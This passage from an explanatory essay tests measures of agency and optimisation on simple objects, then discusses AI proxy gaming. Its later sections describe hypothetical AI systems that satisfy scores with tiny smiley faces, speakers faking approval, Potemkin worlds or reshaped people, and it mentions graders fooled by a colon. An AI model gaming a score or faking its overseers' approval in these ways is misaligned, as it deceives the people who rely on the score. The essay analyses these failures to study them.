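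The definition of an outcome matters too. If the final state includes a video of everything that happened, someone can give the highest value to the state in which the video shows a motionless rock, and Shah's recipe works as before. To prevent this, the observer has to specify which features of the final state count and exclude records of the behaviour. The theorem also assumes a world without uncertainty, and its proof fails when a system can't see the whole state it is in.

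An observer could require that a goal concern outcomes and that assuming it predict the object's behaviour better than physics does. This would exclude the sliding rock, because physics predicts its path better than a preference for the floor does. The thermostat would remain a borderline case. It brings the room towards the same temperature from many starting points, but describing its goal is only about as useful as describing its switch.

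## Which measures of optimisation and agency exclude non-agents?

Researchers have proposed several measures of how strongly something optimises, or of whether it is an agent. Since the thermostat keeps turning out to be borderline, it helps to try all of the measures on the same five objects:

- a rock lying on a beach
- a cap screwed onto a bottle of water
- a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl
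- a thermostat that turns a heater on below 20 °C and off above it
- a program that picks left or right at random and ignores its input.

None of these is an agent under the working definition, because none would behave differently if the effects of its output changed. A measure of agency should therefore exclude all five, but a measure of optimisation need not, since a process can plausibly optimise something without being an agent.

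### Optimisation power

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, discusses a measure by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, on which optimisation produces results that an agent ranks highly and that would rarely arise by themselves. To calculate it, rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst and find the share that are at least as good as the actual one. Then

optimisation power = −log₂(share).

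An outcome in the best 1/1,024 scores 10 bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. Each extra bit halves the number of outcomes that would have been at least as good.

Suppose the bottle holds ten drops of water, and that without a cap each drop is equally likely to end up inside or outside. Only one of the 1,024 possible arrangements has all ten drops inside, so if the owner wants to keep her water, the cap scores 10 bits. The ball also scores 10 bits if the bowl has 1,024 equal patches and somebody wants the ball on the lowest one. The rock does too if somebody divides the beach into 1,024 patches and prefers the one where the rock is.

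Suppose the room could have been at any temperature from 4 to 36 °C with equal probability, and the thermostat's owner wants it within half a degree of 20 °C. That target covers one degree out of 32, so the thermostat scores 5 bits. This is half the rock's score, but the difference comes from how finely the outcomes were divided and doesn't mean that the thermostat did half as well.

The random program makes ten moves, so it has 1,024 possible sequences. If someone ranks the sequences in advance, without ties, the program scores 10 bits in one run out of 1,024 and about 1.4 bits on average. If they wait until the program has finished and then rank its sequence first, it scores 10 bits every time. Fixing the ranking in advance keeps the random program's average low, but it doesn't lower the cap's score, because the cap will hold the water tomorrow as well.

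If the ranking had to reflect the object's own preferences, the rock would get no score because it has none. But we would then have to know which objects have preferences before using the measure. That is reasonable for estimating the power of a mind we already know about, but it doesn't help us find out whether an object has a mind.

### What the bottle cap was meant to show

Filan's bottle cap was a counterexample to definitions of this kind, under which a system optimises something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be without the system. A defender of such a definition can reply that the cap is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser. So Filan added a second example, the human liver, which is hard to describe in any terms. A person without a liver would earn no money, and it is hard to see how her liver could make her much richer by behaving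 differently. The definition therefore seems to imply that her liver optimises her bank balance.

Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to how a system works inside. Ideally, someone could read a program's code and tell whether it optimises anything before running it, but he didn't have a definition that allowed this. One reader of his post suggested requiring a sensor, at least two possible actions, and a link between them that tends to raise some score. The bottle cap fails because it has no sensor and does only one thing. The liver fails as an optimiser of bank balances because it responds to blood and doesn't detect bank balances. The thermostat easily meets all three requirements.

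Other replies suggested robustness as the test. A superintelligent cap with mechanical arms would screw itself back on whenever somebody removed it, whereas an ordinary cap stays on only in a narrow range of circumstances. This seems to describe the difference correctly, but the test's result depends on how we count circumstances. If we count storms, for example, a boulder will stay in place through more of them than a person who has promised to stand there, although only the person is an agent.

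### Flint's optimising systems

Flint defines an optimising system by its robustness. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. Flint looks at whole systems, such as a ball together with its bowl, and doesn't assume that one part optimises another.

The ball in the bowl qualifies (Flint's version is a ball in a valley). It ends up at the bottom wherever in the bowl it starts, even if someone flicks it when it is halfway down. The bottle cap fails because its target set, all the arrangements with the water inside, is no smaller than its basin. A drop that gets out has no tendency to go back in. Flint rejects the rock on the beach for the same reason, since its molecules merely stay together.

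Bouncing billiard balls also fail because, although they eventually come to rest, nudging one changes where they stop. A satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there, so it fails too.

Flint doesn't say whether the thermostat qualifies, but together with its heater and a cold room it clearly meets the definition. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the room returns to 20 °C. The random program fails because its moves don't tend towards a target. But suppose it steers a toy car along a narrow landing with a wall at one end and a staircase at the other. The car will sooner or later go down the stairs and stay there, wherever it started and however often someone nudges it along the landing. The car, the program and the staircase together are then an optimising system, even though the program still chooses its moves at random.

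The rock's exclusion also depends on which configurations the observer compares. If the observer compares the rock's possible heights above the beach, the rock is much like the ball, because it returns to the ground from any height at which someone lets it go.

Even a clear case can have a smaller basin than expected. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by improving an estimate step by step. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program corrects it. Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can store, but some of these don't lead to √2. From a negative estimate close to zero, the program settles on −√2, and from exactly 0 it stops at once because the slope it follows is zero there.

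Flint would accept the ball as an optimising system. He thinks optimisation comes in degrees and calls the ball a weak case, because a barrier on the slope would stop it, whereas a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. He also treats optimising systems as a wider class than goal-directed agents. The wider class includes trees, because a tree keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch, although no part of it controls the growth. On this view, Filan's question about the liver has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

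Retargetability, another property Flint describes, comes closer to agency. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change gives it a different target. Someone can redirect a robot that is moving a vase by altering a few of its memory cells, but no such change will make the ball roll to a new place. A thermostat with a digital setting would also be retargetable. Kenton and colleagues find it unclear how to use this property to pick out the agent within a system, since changing almost any part of a system will change the outcome.

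### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever is best for it. Let *D* be the average probability that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand, and let *A* be the same average for the agent descriptions. If both kinds start out equally likely, then

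P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

The test used a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon had one possible goal associated with it. A device's next move depended on its last move and whatever was directly in front of it.

The odds favoured the agent descriptions by about 940 to 1 when the triangle went straight to a balloon, and the device descriptions by more than 200 million to 1 when it ran in circles for 25 steps. The triangle counted as an agent even on an inefficient trip, when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a balloon that far away is hard to reach by accident.

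When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the result was 0.92 for a device and 0.08 for an agent. This excludes the random program, but only by comparing two poor explanations. A third description, in which all four moves are equally likely at every step, would have made the path about 20 times as probable as the device descriptions did.

The ball counts as a device, like the falling stone, because physics predicts its path better than a goal does. The cap and the resting rock are also devices, as long as the observer gives less weight to more complicated goals. The thermostat could count as either a device or an agent. If its rule and its goal take the same number of bits to state, and both predict its behaviour perfectly, the probability that it is an agent is ½. If the goal takes one more bit, the probability drops to ⅓. This dependence on wording is undesirable, but it may indicate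 that there is little to find out about whether a thermostat is an agent.

Kenton and colleagues make two criticisms of this measure. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, every description is short, so naming a goal can't make it much shorter. A single choice between left and right, for example, takes one bit to report. The measure also depends only on what a system actually did, so accidental behaviour can count as purposeful. A toy that runs on a hidden rail to the balloon would have the same 940 to 1 ratio and so count as an agent.

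### Changing the consequences

Kenton and colleagues avoid such accidents by intervening. They define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. The tester changes what an action leads to, gives the system a chance to learn about the change, and checks whether its policy has changed.

The full procedure also checks for coincidences. Suppose a landlord installs a new heater, and its vibration shakes a loose thermostat so that it switches at 17 °C instead of 20 °C. The thermostat's rule has changed along with the consequences of switching. But if the landlord cuts the wire between them, so that the thermostat has no effect, the vibration still changes the rule. The change therefore wasn't caused by the effects of switching. By contrast, a mouse that has learned which way to run for cheese stops responding to changes in the cheese's position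 once its running has no effect on where it ends up.

A similar check separates what an agent wants from what it uses to get it. The mouse on the ice changes its behaviour when the ice gets so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, which shows that it cares about its position only because of the cheese.

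All five objects fail the test, including the rock and the thermostat, which are Kenton and colleagues' own examples of non-agents. The cap would still hold the water in if the water turned to acid and began eating through the bottle. The ball would still roll to the bottom if a hammer were going to smash it there, and the random program would keep tossing its coin whatever the consequences.

As before, the thermostat counts as an agent only together with its designers. The same is true of the cap, since its manufacturer would make larger caps if bottles had wider necks. It is probably also true of the random program, if its author would have written something else for a game in which random moves lose. Only the rock on the beach doesn't count, because it has no maker. Kenton and colleagues defend including the creation process, arguing that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness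 from it. That seems correct, but including it makes nearly every manufactured object count as an agent together with its makers.

Kenton and colleagues also prove that their procedure identifies agents without false positives, under five assumptions. One is that only decisions respond in the way the test looks for, so the proof doesn't rule out the possibility that a non-agent might respond that way too. A population of peacocks arguably does. If peahens began to prefer short tails, tails would get shorter over many generations, and if tails stopped affecting mating, the peahens' preference would no longer affect tail length. More experiments of this kind won't settle whether the population is an agent or a false positive.

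*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that the procedure also depends on the modeller to label some variables as mechanisms, meaning lasting facts about how things work, and others as ordinary events. In the mouse's world, the chance that the cheese is on the left is a mechanism, and the cheese being on the left today is an event. The paper includes diagrams of essentially the same mouse with and without mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent in only one of them.

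### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need these labels and gives a degree instead of a yes or no. It measures how much better than chance someone could predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal.

The calculation starts from a utility function *U*. For each average utility that the system could achieve, find the policy that achieves it while otherwise choosing as randomly as possible. These comparison policies range from perfect pursuit of *U*, through pure chance, to perfect avoidance. For a single decision with *k* possible actions, the score is

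MEG = max<sub>*p*</sub> E[log *p*(action | situation) − log(1/*k*)],

where *p* runs over the comparison policies and E is the average over what the system actually does. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, entropy being a measure of randomness. If the system makes several decisions, add up the terms inside the average.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, with both equally common, and runs towards it 80% of the time. The comparison policy that predicts it best also runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, the average log probability that this policy gives to the mouse's choice is

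0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always ran towards the cheese, a perfect prediction would average 0, and the score would be 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and a mouse that never gets the cheese isn't just unlucky. They mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The random program scores 0 whatever the utility function.

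The observer often doesn't know what a system might want. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend on whether the mouse gets the cheese. A null system's score depends greatly on the choice of class. The table gives the scores, derived from the formula, for a clockwork toy that always moves right, whatever it meets.

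| What the utility may depend on | Goal that fits the toy best | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the cheese, which is equally often on either side | None does better than chance | 0 |
| Getting the cheese, which is always on the right | Getting the cheese | 0.69 |
| Where the toy ends up | Being on the right | 0.69 |
| Which way the toy moves | Moving right | 0.69 |

A constant policy can get the highest possible score when the utility function isn't fixed in advance. MacDermott and colleagues note, for the case in the last row, that with a rich enough class of utility functions, any policy that never chooses at random is maximally directed towards its own actions. They suggest measuring goal-directedness with respect to other variables, such as the state of the world. This isn't always enough, because in the third row the toy's final position reveals which way it moved. In the second row,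 the score is the maximum even for a utility function fixed in advance, because the cheese never moves. Only the first row gives a useful measure, because there the cheese changes sides.

The ball and the thermostat score well even when the situation varies. The ball rolls towards the centre of the bowl from either side, just as a perfect mouse runs to its cheese. If the modeller treats rolling left and rolling right as two actions and the bottom of the bowl as the target, the ball scores 0.69 for each move. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one also scores 0.69 for each decision.

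A rock with only one possible action scores 0, since log 1 = 0. If the modeller adds "move" as an option and lets the utility depend on the rock's position, the rock scores 0.69. The cap gets the same score for keeping the water in if the modeller counts coming loose as a possible action. MEG has this difficulty because it compares predictions that assume a goal with pure chance. Orseau and colleagues compare them with predictions from a mechanical description, so the ball fails their test.

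A simulation by MacDermott and colleagues shows how much a free choice of utility function matters. The system crosses a windy grid next to a cliff to reach a goal square. When they enlarged the goal from one square to three, the score for the known utility function fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies could succeed and success was therefore weaker evidence that the system was trying to reach the goal. When they left the utility function open, the score stayed between about 32 and 36 for goals of one to four squares. The system always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the known one.

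MEG did detect randomness. Another experiment replaced some of a good policy's actions with random ones. As the share of random actions rose from 10% to 90%, the score with an unknown utility function fell from 26.1 to 0.09. A modeller can therefore use MEG with some confidence to exclude noise, but it won't exclude a reliable object unless they choose the options and targets with that object in mind.

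### A requirement on information processing

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan and colleagues propose a condition that depends on how a system works internally. They argue that behaviour can mislead, since the best poker player at the table can lose because of bad cards. They divide systems into three classes. A Class I system has no memory and responds only to its current input. A Class II system's response also depends on an internal state, but the rule for combining input and state is fixed. In a Class III system, the system's earlier activity changes the rule itself.

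One proposal is that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to Class III isn't enough. The rock, the cap and the ball don't qualify because they never change how they respond, and the random program doesn't qualify because it doesn't use its input.

The thermostat fails too. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, but bang-bang control is just the engineering term for switching something fully on or fully off. They also say that, apart from noise, you can work out a Class I system's input from its output, but you can't tell from "heater on" whether the room is at 5 °C or 15 °C. The thermostat fails in either class, because even Class II is below the required class. A thermostat that adjusts its own threshold is harder to classify. They put it in Class I, which seems correct only if something other than its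 own past activity drives the adjustment.

Some non-agents probably meet the condition. A river carves the bed that guides its later flow, so its response to rain changes with its history. This doesn't refute the condition, which is only supposed to be necessary, but an agent that failed it would. A route planner may be such an agent. Suppose it receives a description of the roads and always searches for the fastest journey by the same method. If someone tells it that a bridge has closed, it picks another route, because its original choice would now have a different effect. That makes it an agent in the working sense, at least within the world of its map, although its method never changes. Kagan and colleagues could reply that real agency requires more, and most people would probably agree that a route planner lacks it. But the condition would then be part of their definition of agency rather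 than a discovery about it.

### Where the exclusions come from

Flint changes the ball's position, and the ball returns. Kenton and colleagues instead change what happens when the ball arrives, and it rolls there anyway. A mechanism that pushes reliably in one direction can pass the first kind of test, but passing the second requires responding to where the pushing leads. The second kind is also harder to carry out, because the tester has to be able to alter the consequences and give the system a fair chance to learn of the change.

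The other exclusions of the ball, the cap and the rock depend either on examining the system's internals, as with Class III, or on a stipulation. Orseau and colleagues stipulate how much weight each description gets before anyone observes the system. With MEG, the modeller stipulates which actions were possible and what the utility may depend on. With optimisation power, someone has to stipulate whose ranking to use.

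In the table, "in" means that an object counts as an optimiser or an agent, or meets the necessary condition, and "out" means that it doesn't. An asterisk marks a verdict stated by the people who proposed the measure. The other verdicts follow from applying their definitions to the five objects as described above.

| Measure | Rock | Bottle cap | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat | Random program | What does the excluding |
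|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power, with any ranking fixed in advance | In | In | In | In | Out on average | Stipulating the ranking |
| Flint's optimising system | Out* | Out* | In, weakly* | In, with heater and room | Out, unless its surroundings trap it | Intervening on the object's state |
| Agent or device | Out | Out | Out | Borderline* | Out, 0.08* | Stipulating prior weights |
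| Adaptation test, without the makers | Out* | Out | Out | Out* | Out | Intervening on the consequences |
| MEG, with the utility function left open | In, if moving is an option | In, if coming loose is an option | In | In | Out* | Stipulating options and targets |
| Class III condition | Out | Out | Out | Out* | Out | Looking inside |

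## What if the score is about the world and objects can stand in for people?

In the rock, cap and thermostat examples, the observer scored the object itself. People also score states of the world, and then an object can supply whatever the score measures, as the tenant's hand-warmer did.

Objects can replace people in a score too. Suppose a score is meant to measure how happy people are but counts something happy people produce, such as smiles. If it takes less effort to get smiles from an object than from a person, putting the same effort into objects will raise the score further.

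### Teaching a machine to value smiles

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed a way to make superintelligent machines safe. He didn't trust rules such as Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes. He wanted machines to love people instead. Engineers would first build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines, as the reward that guides everything else the complex machines learn.

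In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, given enough power, would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. These pictures would take far less to make than happy people, who need food, company and years of care. In the notation of the first section, *f* is the number of smiles the detector finds and *g* is how happy people are. The two rise together as long as only people smile, but the tiny faces would raise *f* without raising *g*, under conditions that nobody saw in training (extremal Goodhart).

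In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), an email to several discussion lists, Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than any person and certainly wouldn't be fooled by tiny smileys. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), his public response, he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because the machine is supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

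Yudkowsky (2006), answering in the same email thread, agreed that the machine could tell the tiny faces from smiles, which is trivial because two pictures differ if any of their pixels do. His question was whether the machine would put both in the same class, which the pictures alone don't determine.

His later blog post *Magical Categories* counts the ways to sort images into smiles and non-smiles. In a smaller example, three black-or-white pixels can form 8 images, and there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 ways to sort them. If a trainer labels five of the images, 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 of those ways still agree with every label. A 256-by-256 image of such pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 to the power of that. No trainer can label more than a tiny fraction of the images. The sorting the machine learns therefore depends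 on how it generalises, and it may not generalise as the trainer would.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story that he admits may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photos of forest with tanks and 50 without. It then classified another 100 photos perfectly, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on new ones. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to detect clouds. As Yudkowsky notes in his email, a researcher who wanted a cloud detector could have used the same photos, and would have thought the network stupid if it had learned to detect tanks.

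Hibbard's 2001 design has a detector that simple machines learn early on and a planner that becomes far more capable. The charge of contradiction seems to miss that the planner could know a smiley isn't a happy person, just as the tenant knows the room is cold, and still make smileys because the detector determines its reward. The language-model graders that accepted a colon as an answer are a modest real example, since they can surely tell a colon from a worked solution.

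### Tiny speakers that say "Good job!"

Hibbard's better reply was that he had already changed the design. In a 2004 paper, he proposed that the machine keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and that its reward for getting this right be agreement from the humans it currently recognises. In a second email, he repudiated hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version, in which the machine gives more weight to unhappiness than to happiness and counts a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it has no reason to kill unhappy people.

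Yudkowsky thought the new layer would fail the same way as the old one, because a machine rewarded for people's agreement could build tiny speakers that play "Yes! Good job!"

Hibbard answered that people constantly rely on shared classifications, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the consensus, which is very clear that a tiny smiley is not a human. For ordinary cases he was probably right, and image models have since become very good at learning human categories. But the machine has to learn the consensus from signals of agreement, and the speakers produce those signals too. Yudkowsky showed that doing well on the training examples isn't enough to rule out this failure, though he didn't show that it must happen.

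Hibbard (2012) later admitted a different mistake in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. His machine would get more reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He then considered the argument about smiley faces moot. It may be moot for the design he had abandoned, but others can still train machines on signs of happiness.

The modified people in Hibbard's note are real, so no object stands in for anyone. In a similar case in *Magical Categories*, the detector accepts exactly the right human expressions, and the machine wires people's faces into permanent smiles. Counting only living people's smiles would exclude the tiny faces, but it wouldn't prevent either of these cases.

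### A world with nobody behind the façade

*Why Agent Foundations?* starts with what Wentworth calls the obvious stupid idea for making an AI safe, which is to have people label outcomes as good or bad and train the AI to bring about the good ones. The labels record how things look to the labellers, which is usually a decent guide to how things are. But with enough optimisation, the AI produces a "Potemkin village world", designed to look wonderful with nothing behind the façade.

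Wentworth adds that there might not even be any living people behind a high score, because happy people don't always look happy. Suppose a camera scores a street by the share of faces that are smiling, and that contented people smile a fifth of the time and miserable people a twentieth. The camera works well on real streets, giving about 0.20 to a street of contented people and 0.05 to a street of miserable ones. But a street containing only posters of smiling faces scores 1, and replacing even a contented person with a poster raises a street's score.

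Wentworth chose a bad strategy to explain how it fails, so the world he describes isn't a forecast. But the same failure can happen without anyone intending it. It only requires an AI that can make large changes and has learned a score that depends on appearances.

### Can a very intelligent system care only about paperclips?

The smile detector results from a mistake, since its designers wanted happiness. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a reason not to count on even a very intelligent machine to notice the mistake and correct it. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends.

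On this view a machine could understand exactly what its designers wanted and have no reason to do it. It might not even have acquired its goal by mistake. Bostrom's examples of possible goals are to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate the digits of pi for ever, and maximise the number of paperclips. He thinks goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human values. The paperclip maker is an agent by any definition, but the world that best satisfies its goal could contain nothing but paperclips.

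A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) connects the tiny smileys to Hume's law, the principle that no set of facts implies what anyone ought to do. More cognitive power gives a machine more facts, but those facts alone don't change its goals.

A very intelligent agent might reflect on its goal and find it worthless. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) points out that greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. So it matters whether "people would be better than paperclips" is true. If "better" means better for the agent's own goal, the claim is false for the paperclip maker, and thinking harder won't change its mind. If some things are objectively better, it is less certain that the agent would keep its goal. Bostrom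 replies that even then an agent might be excellent at planning but unable to grasp moral facts.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are absolutely separate. The paper argues that real intelligence is tied to values, since perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

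This is a serious objection to treating every combination as equally likely. Bostrom accepts something similar for space aliens, which he would expect to care about food, injury and offspring because they evolved. But an AI system learns from data and rewards that developers choose. Its learning may be as value-laden as an animal's. If so, its values come partly from the score, and a score that counts objects is a bad source of values.

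The objection also applies mainly to one version of the thesis. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak one, that nearly every pairing is possible in some environment. It claims counterexamples only to the strong version. Bostrom also allows exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. The weak version is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee concern for people. It doesn't establish how often a capable system would lack that concern, and Bostrom's thesis is only about what is logically possible.

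### What happens to the things a score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) models a world whose state has several attributes. A person wants more of each, but a machine's score depends on only some of them. All of the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. The machine keeps raising its score for as long as it can.

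Under these assumptions, the machine takes resources from the omitted attributes until those attributes reach their lowest levels. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when this makes the person's overall utility fall without limit.

For example, suppose the staff of a care home divide 100 hours a week between cleaning, which the score counts, and talking with residents, which it doesn't. Let the residents' wellbeing be ln *c* + ln *v*, where *c* is the hours spent cleaning and *v* the hours spent talking.

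| Hours of cleaning (the score) | Hours of conversation | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

Wellbeing rises with the score up to 50 hours, so a manager who checked early would see no problem. After that, wellbeing falls without limit as conversation approaches zero. The fall is unlimited because the logarithm makes a complete lack of conversation infinitely bad. If wellbeing were √*c* + √*v* instead, it would fall only from 14.1 at its peak to 10.

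The competition for resources also matters. If the cleaners talk with residents while they work, more cleaning can mean more conversation, even though nobody counts the conversation. But the model seems to fit cases where the omitted attribute gets in the way of the score. People often get in the way, as in a care home, which would be cleanest with no residents.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by revising the score as the machine works, or by using a score that refers to every attribute. If the camera's score left out whether the faces belong to real people, its designers could try adding that, which would require measuring something that only agents have.

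### Three light switches in an empty room

An agent can affect what happens, so a designer might try to measure that. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a quantity called empowerment, which is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to later states of the world:

empowerment = max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A*; *S*′).

Here *A* is the action, *S*′ is the later state, and *I* is their mutual information, the number of bits you learn about the state by learning the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions *p*(*a*) on actions. A person with tools and an open door has more empowerment than a prisoner in a bare cell, so empowerment looks promising as a measure of whether people are in control of their lives.

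A panel of three independent light switches has 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 settings, and each produces a different pattern of lights, so the capacity is log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. If one switch jams, the capacity drops to 2 bits. If all three switches work but each light independently does the opposite of its switch's setting 11% of the time, each switch contributes about half a bit, for a total of about 1.5 bits.

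These calculations don't require a person at the panel, because capacity is a property of the channel. It is a maximum taken over every way somebody could choose the settings, and it stays the same if nobody chooses them. A machine that had to maximise the total empowerment in a building could therefore fill it with switches and keep people out.

Measuring how much control anyone actually uses makes the problem worse. Suppose a program sets the three switches at random every minute. The mutual information between its choices and the lights is 3 bits, the highest possible. A woman who always turns on the same light to read by gets 0 bits, because her choice never varies.

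A designer can avoid this by specifying whose actions count, as people who use empowerment normally do. The woman's empowerment then covers only what she can do, and an empty room contributes nothing. But the designer has picked out the agent before the calculation starts, so empowerment can't be used to detect her.

### Preserving people's options

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, want AI systems to preserve human agency in addition to doing what people intend. They argue that an AI can reshape people's intentions, so satisfying those intentions isn't enough. Feelings of control aren't a safe measure either, because people can feel in control when they aren't. A machine scored on how free people feel could create another façade by making people feel free without making them any freer.

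They define agency as the future availability of options that lead to wellbeing. Each goal *g* open to a person gets a value *f*(*g*) for how much it would contribute to her wellbeing and how able she is to achieve it. (This *f* is not the proxy.) Her agency is the sum of these values. The machine picks the action that maximizes reward plus her agency after the action.

Mitelut and colleagues notice that a large gain in one goal could then outweigh the complete loss of another. To prevent this, they multiply the new value of any goal that has become less valuable by a factor ζ (zeta). As written, this doesn't work if a lost goal has a value of 0. Suppose a man can paint or see his friends, each with a value of 10, and an action raises painting to 25 but makes it impossible for him to see his friends. The new total is 25 + ζ × 0 = 25, which is more than the original 20 whatever ζ is. Subtracting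 a multiple of the loss from the new total would do what they intend. With a multiple of 2, the result would be 25 − 2 × 10 = 5.

The proposal handles the switch panel better than empowerment does, because it counts only goals that promote a human's wellbeing, and an empty panel has none. But the formula assumes that somebody has already identified the humans. The version for several people adds up everyone's agency, so anything the machine mistakes for a person with many good options raises the total. A thousand convincing mannequins could therefore add more to the total than an improvement in one person's life.

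Mitelut and colleagues also want AI systems to take over more of the evaluation, because people will find it hard to predict how a very capable system's actions affect their future options. That worry is reasonable, but the system that benefits from a mannequin would then also decide whether the mannequin counts as a person.

### A grid with a higher score than a brain

Consciousness researchers have had a similar argument. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory treats a quantity called Φ (phi) as the amount of consciousness in a system. Φ measures roughly how much the system's parts affect one another beyond what they would do separately. A brain should have a high Φ, and a heap of unconnected light sensors should have none.

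In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, that simple circuits can have a higher Φ than a brain. He described networks of logic gates wired so that cutting one in half always severs many connections. Such a network might do nothing except apply an error-correcting code. Its Φ grows with its size, so a large enough network would have a higher Φ than any brain.

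Tononi accepted the result. He replied that the wiring needn't even be elaborate, since a large flat grid of simple gates would also have a high Φ and would be conscious. In his view, a well-supported theory should correct our intuitions about what is conscious. Aaronson thought a theory has to get the clear cases right first, because otherwise it's unclear why anyone should call what it measures consciousness.

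Aaronson and Tononi agree on the grid's score but disagree about how Φ relates to consciousness. Aaronson treats Φ as a proxy that a grid can satisfy without having a mind, while Tononi holds that Φ is what consciousness is, so for him there is no gap between *f* and *g*, just as there is none for the freight lift's weight limit. Calculating Φ for more circuits won't settle this. Consciousness is different from agency, since a grid could conceivably have experiences without choosing anything, but the same dispute can arise over a detector of agents.

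### Checking that somebody is there

Suppose the designers of a smile score count a smile only if it belongs to an agent. They then need a detector of agents, which must rely on some measurable property that an object without agency may also have. The measures of agency in the previous section excluded the rock only with the help of experiments or stipulations. Any further detector added to check the first has the same problem.

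Hibbard's redesign can be read as an attempt to stop this regress by letting the humans recognised so far decide who else is human. Suppose they decide by majority vote, which his proposal doesn't specify. If the detector admits 3 chirping speakers to a group of 100 people, the people vote them out. If it admits 101, and their chirps are counted as votes for the speakers and against the people, the people are outvoted and removed. The vote corrects small mistakes but makes large ones permanent, so the detector still has to be fairly good at the start.

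*The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a list of Hibbard's writings, summarises his later proposal that designers score the machine's model of the world instead of its sensor readings. A machine that considered taping a hand-warmer to its own thermometer would then predict a cold room and a low score, so it would leave the thermometer alone. This is a good answer to self-deception, but the designers still have to specify which things in the model are people.

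An imperfect detector can be good enough if fooling it takes more resources than keeping a real person happy. Suppose it takes 1,000 units of some resource to keep one person happy, and 1 unit to make a picture that passes as a happy person. A detector that also requires conversation and a moving body might raise the requirement for a fake to 200 units, but faking would still be the more efficient way to raise the score. Once a fake takes more than 1,000 units, looking after real people is more efficient. However, a more capable machine may learn to make fakes with fewer resources, so the designers can't assume that a detector that works today will keep working.

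A definition that matched the goal exactly would end the regress. Wentworth calls such a definition a "True Name" and gives the example of engineers who want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio. If the radio signal has zero mutual information with the internal signals, no adversary can extract anything from it, whereas with only zero correlation, an adversary might still extract information using more elaborate statistics. Nobody has a comparable definition of a person being in the room. Mutual information would not work, because the empty room with three switches can provide as much of it as an occupied one.

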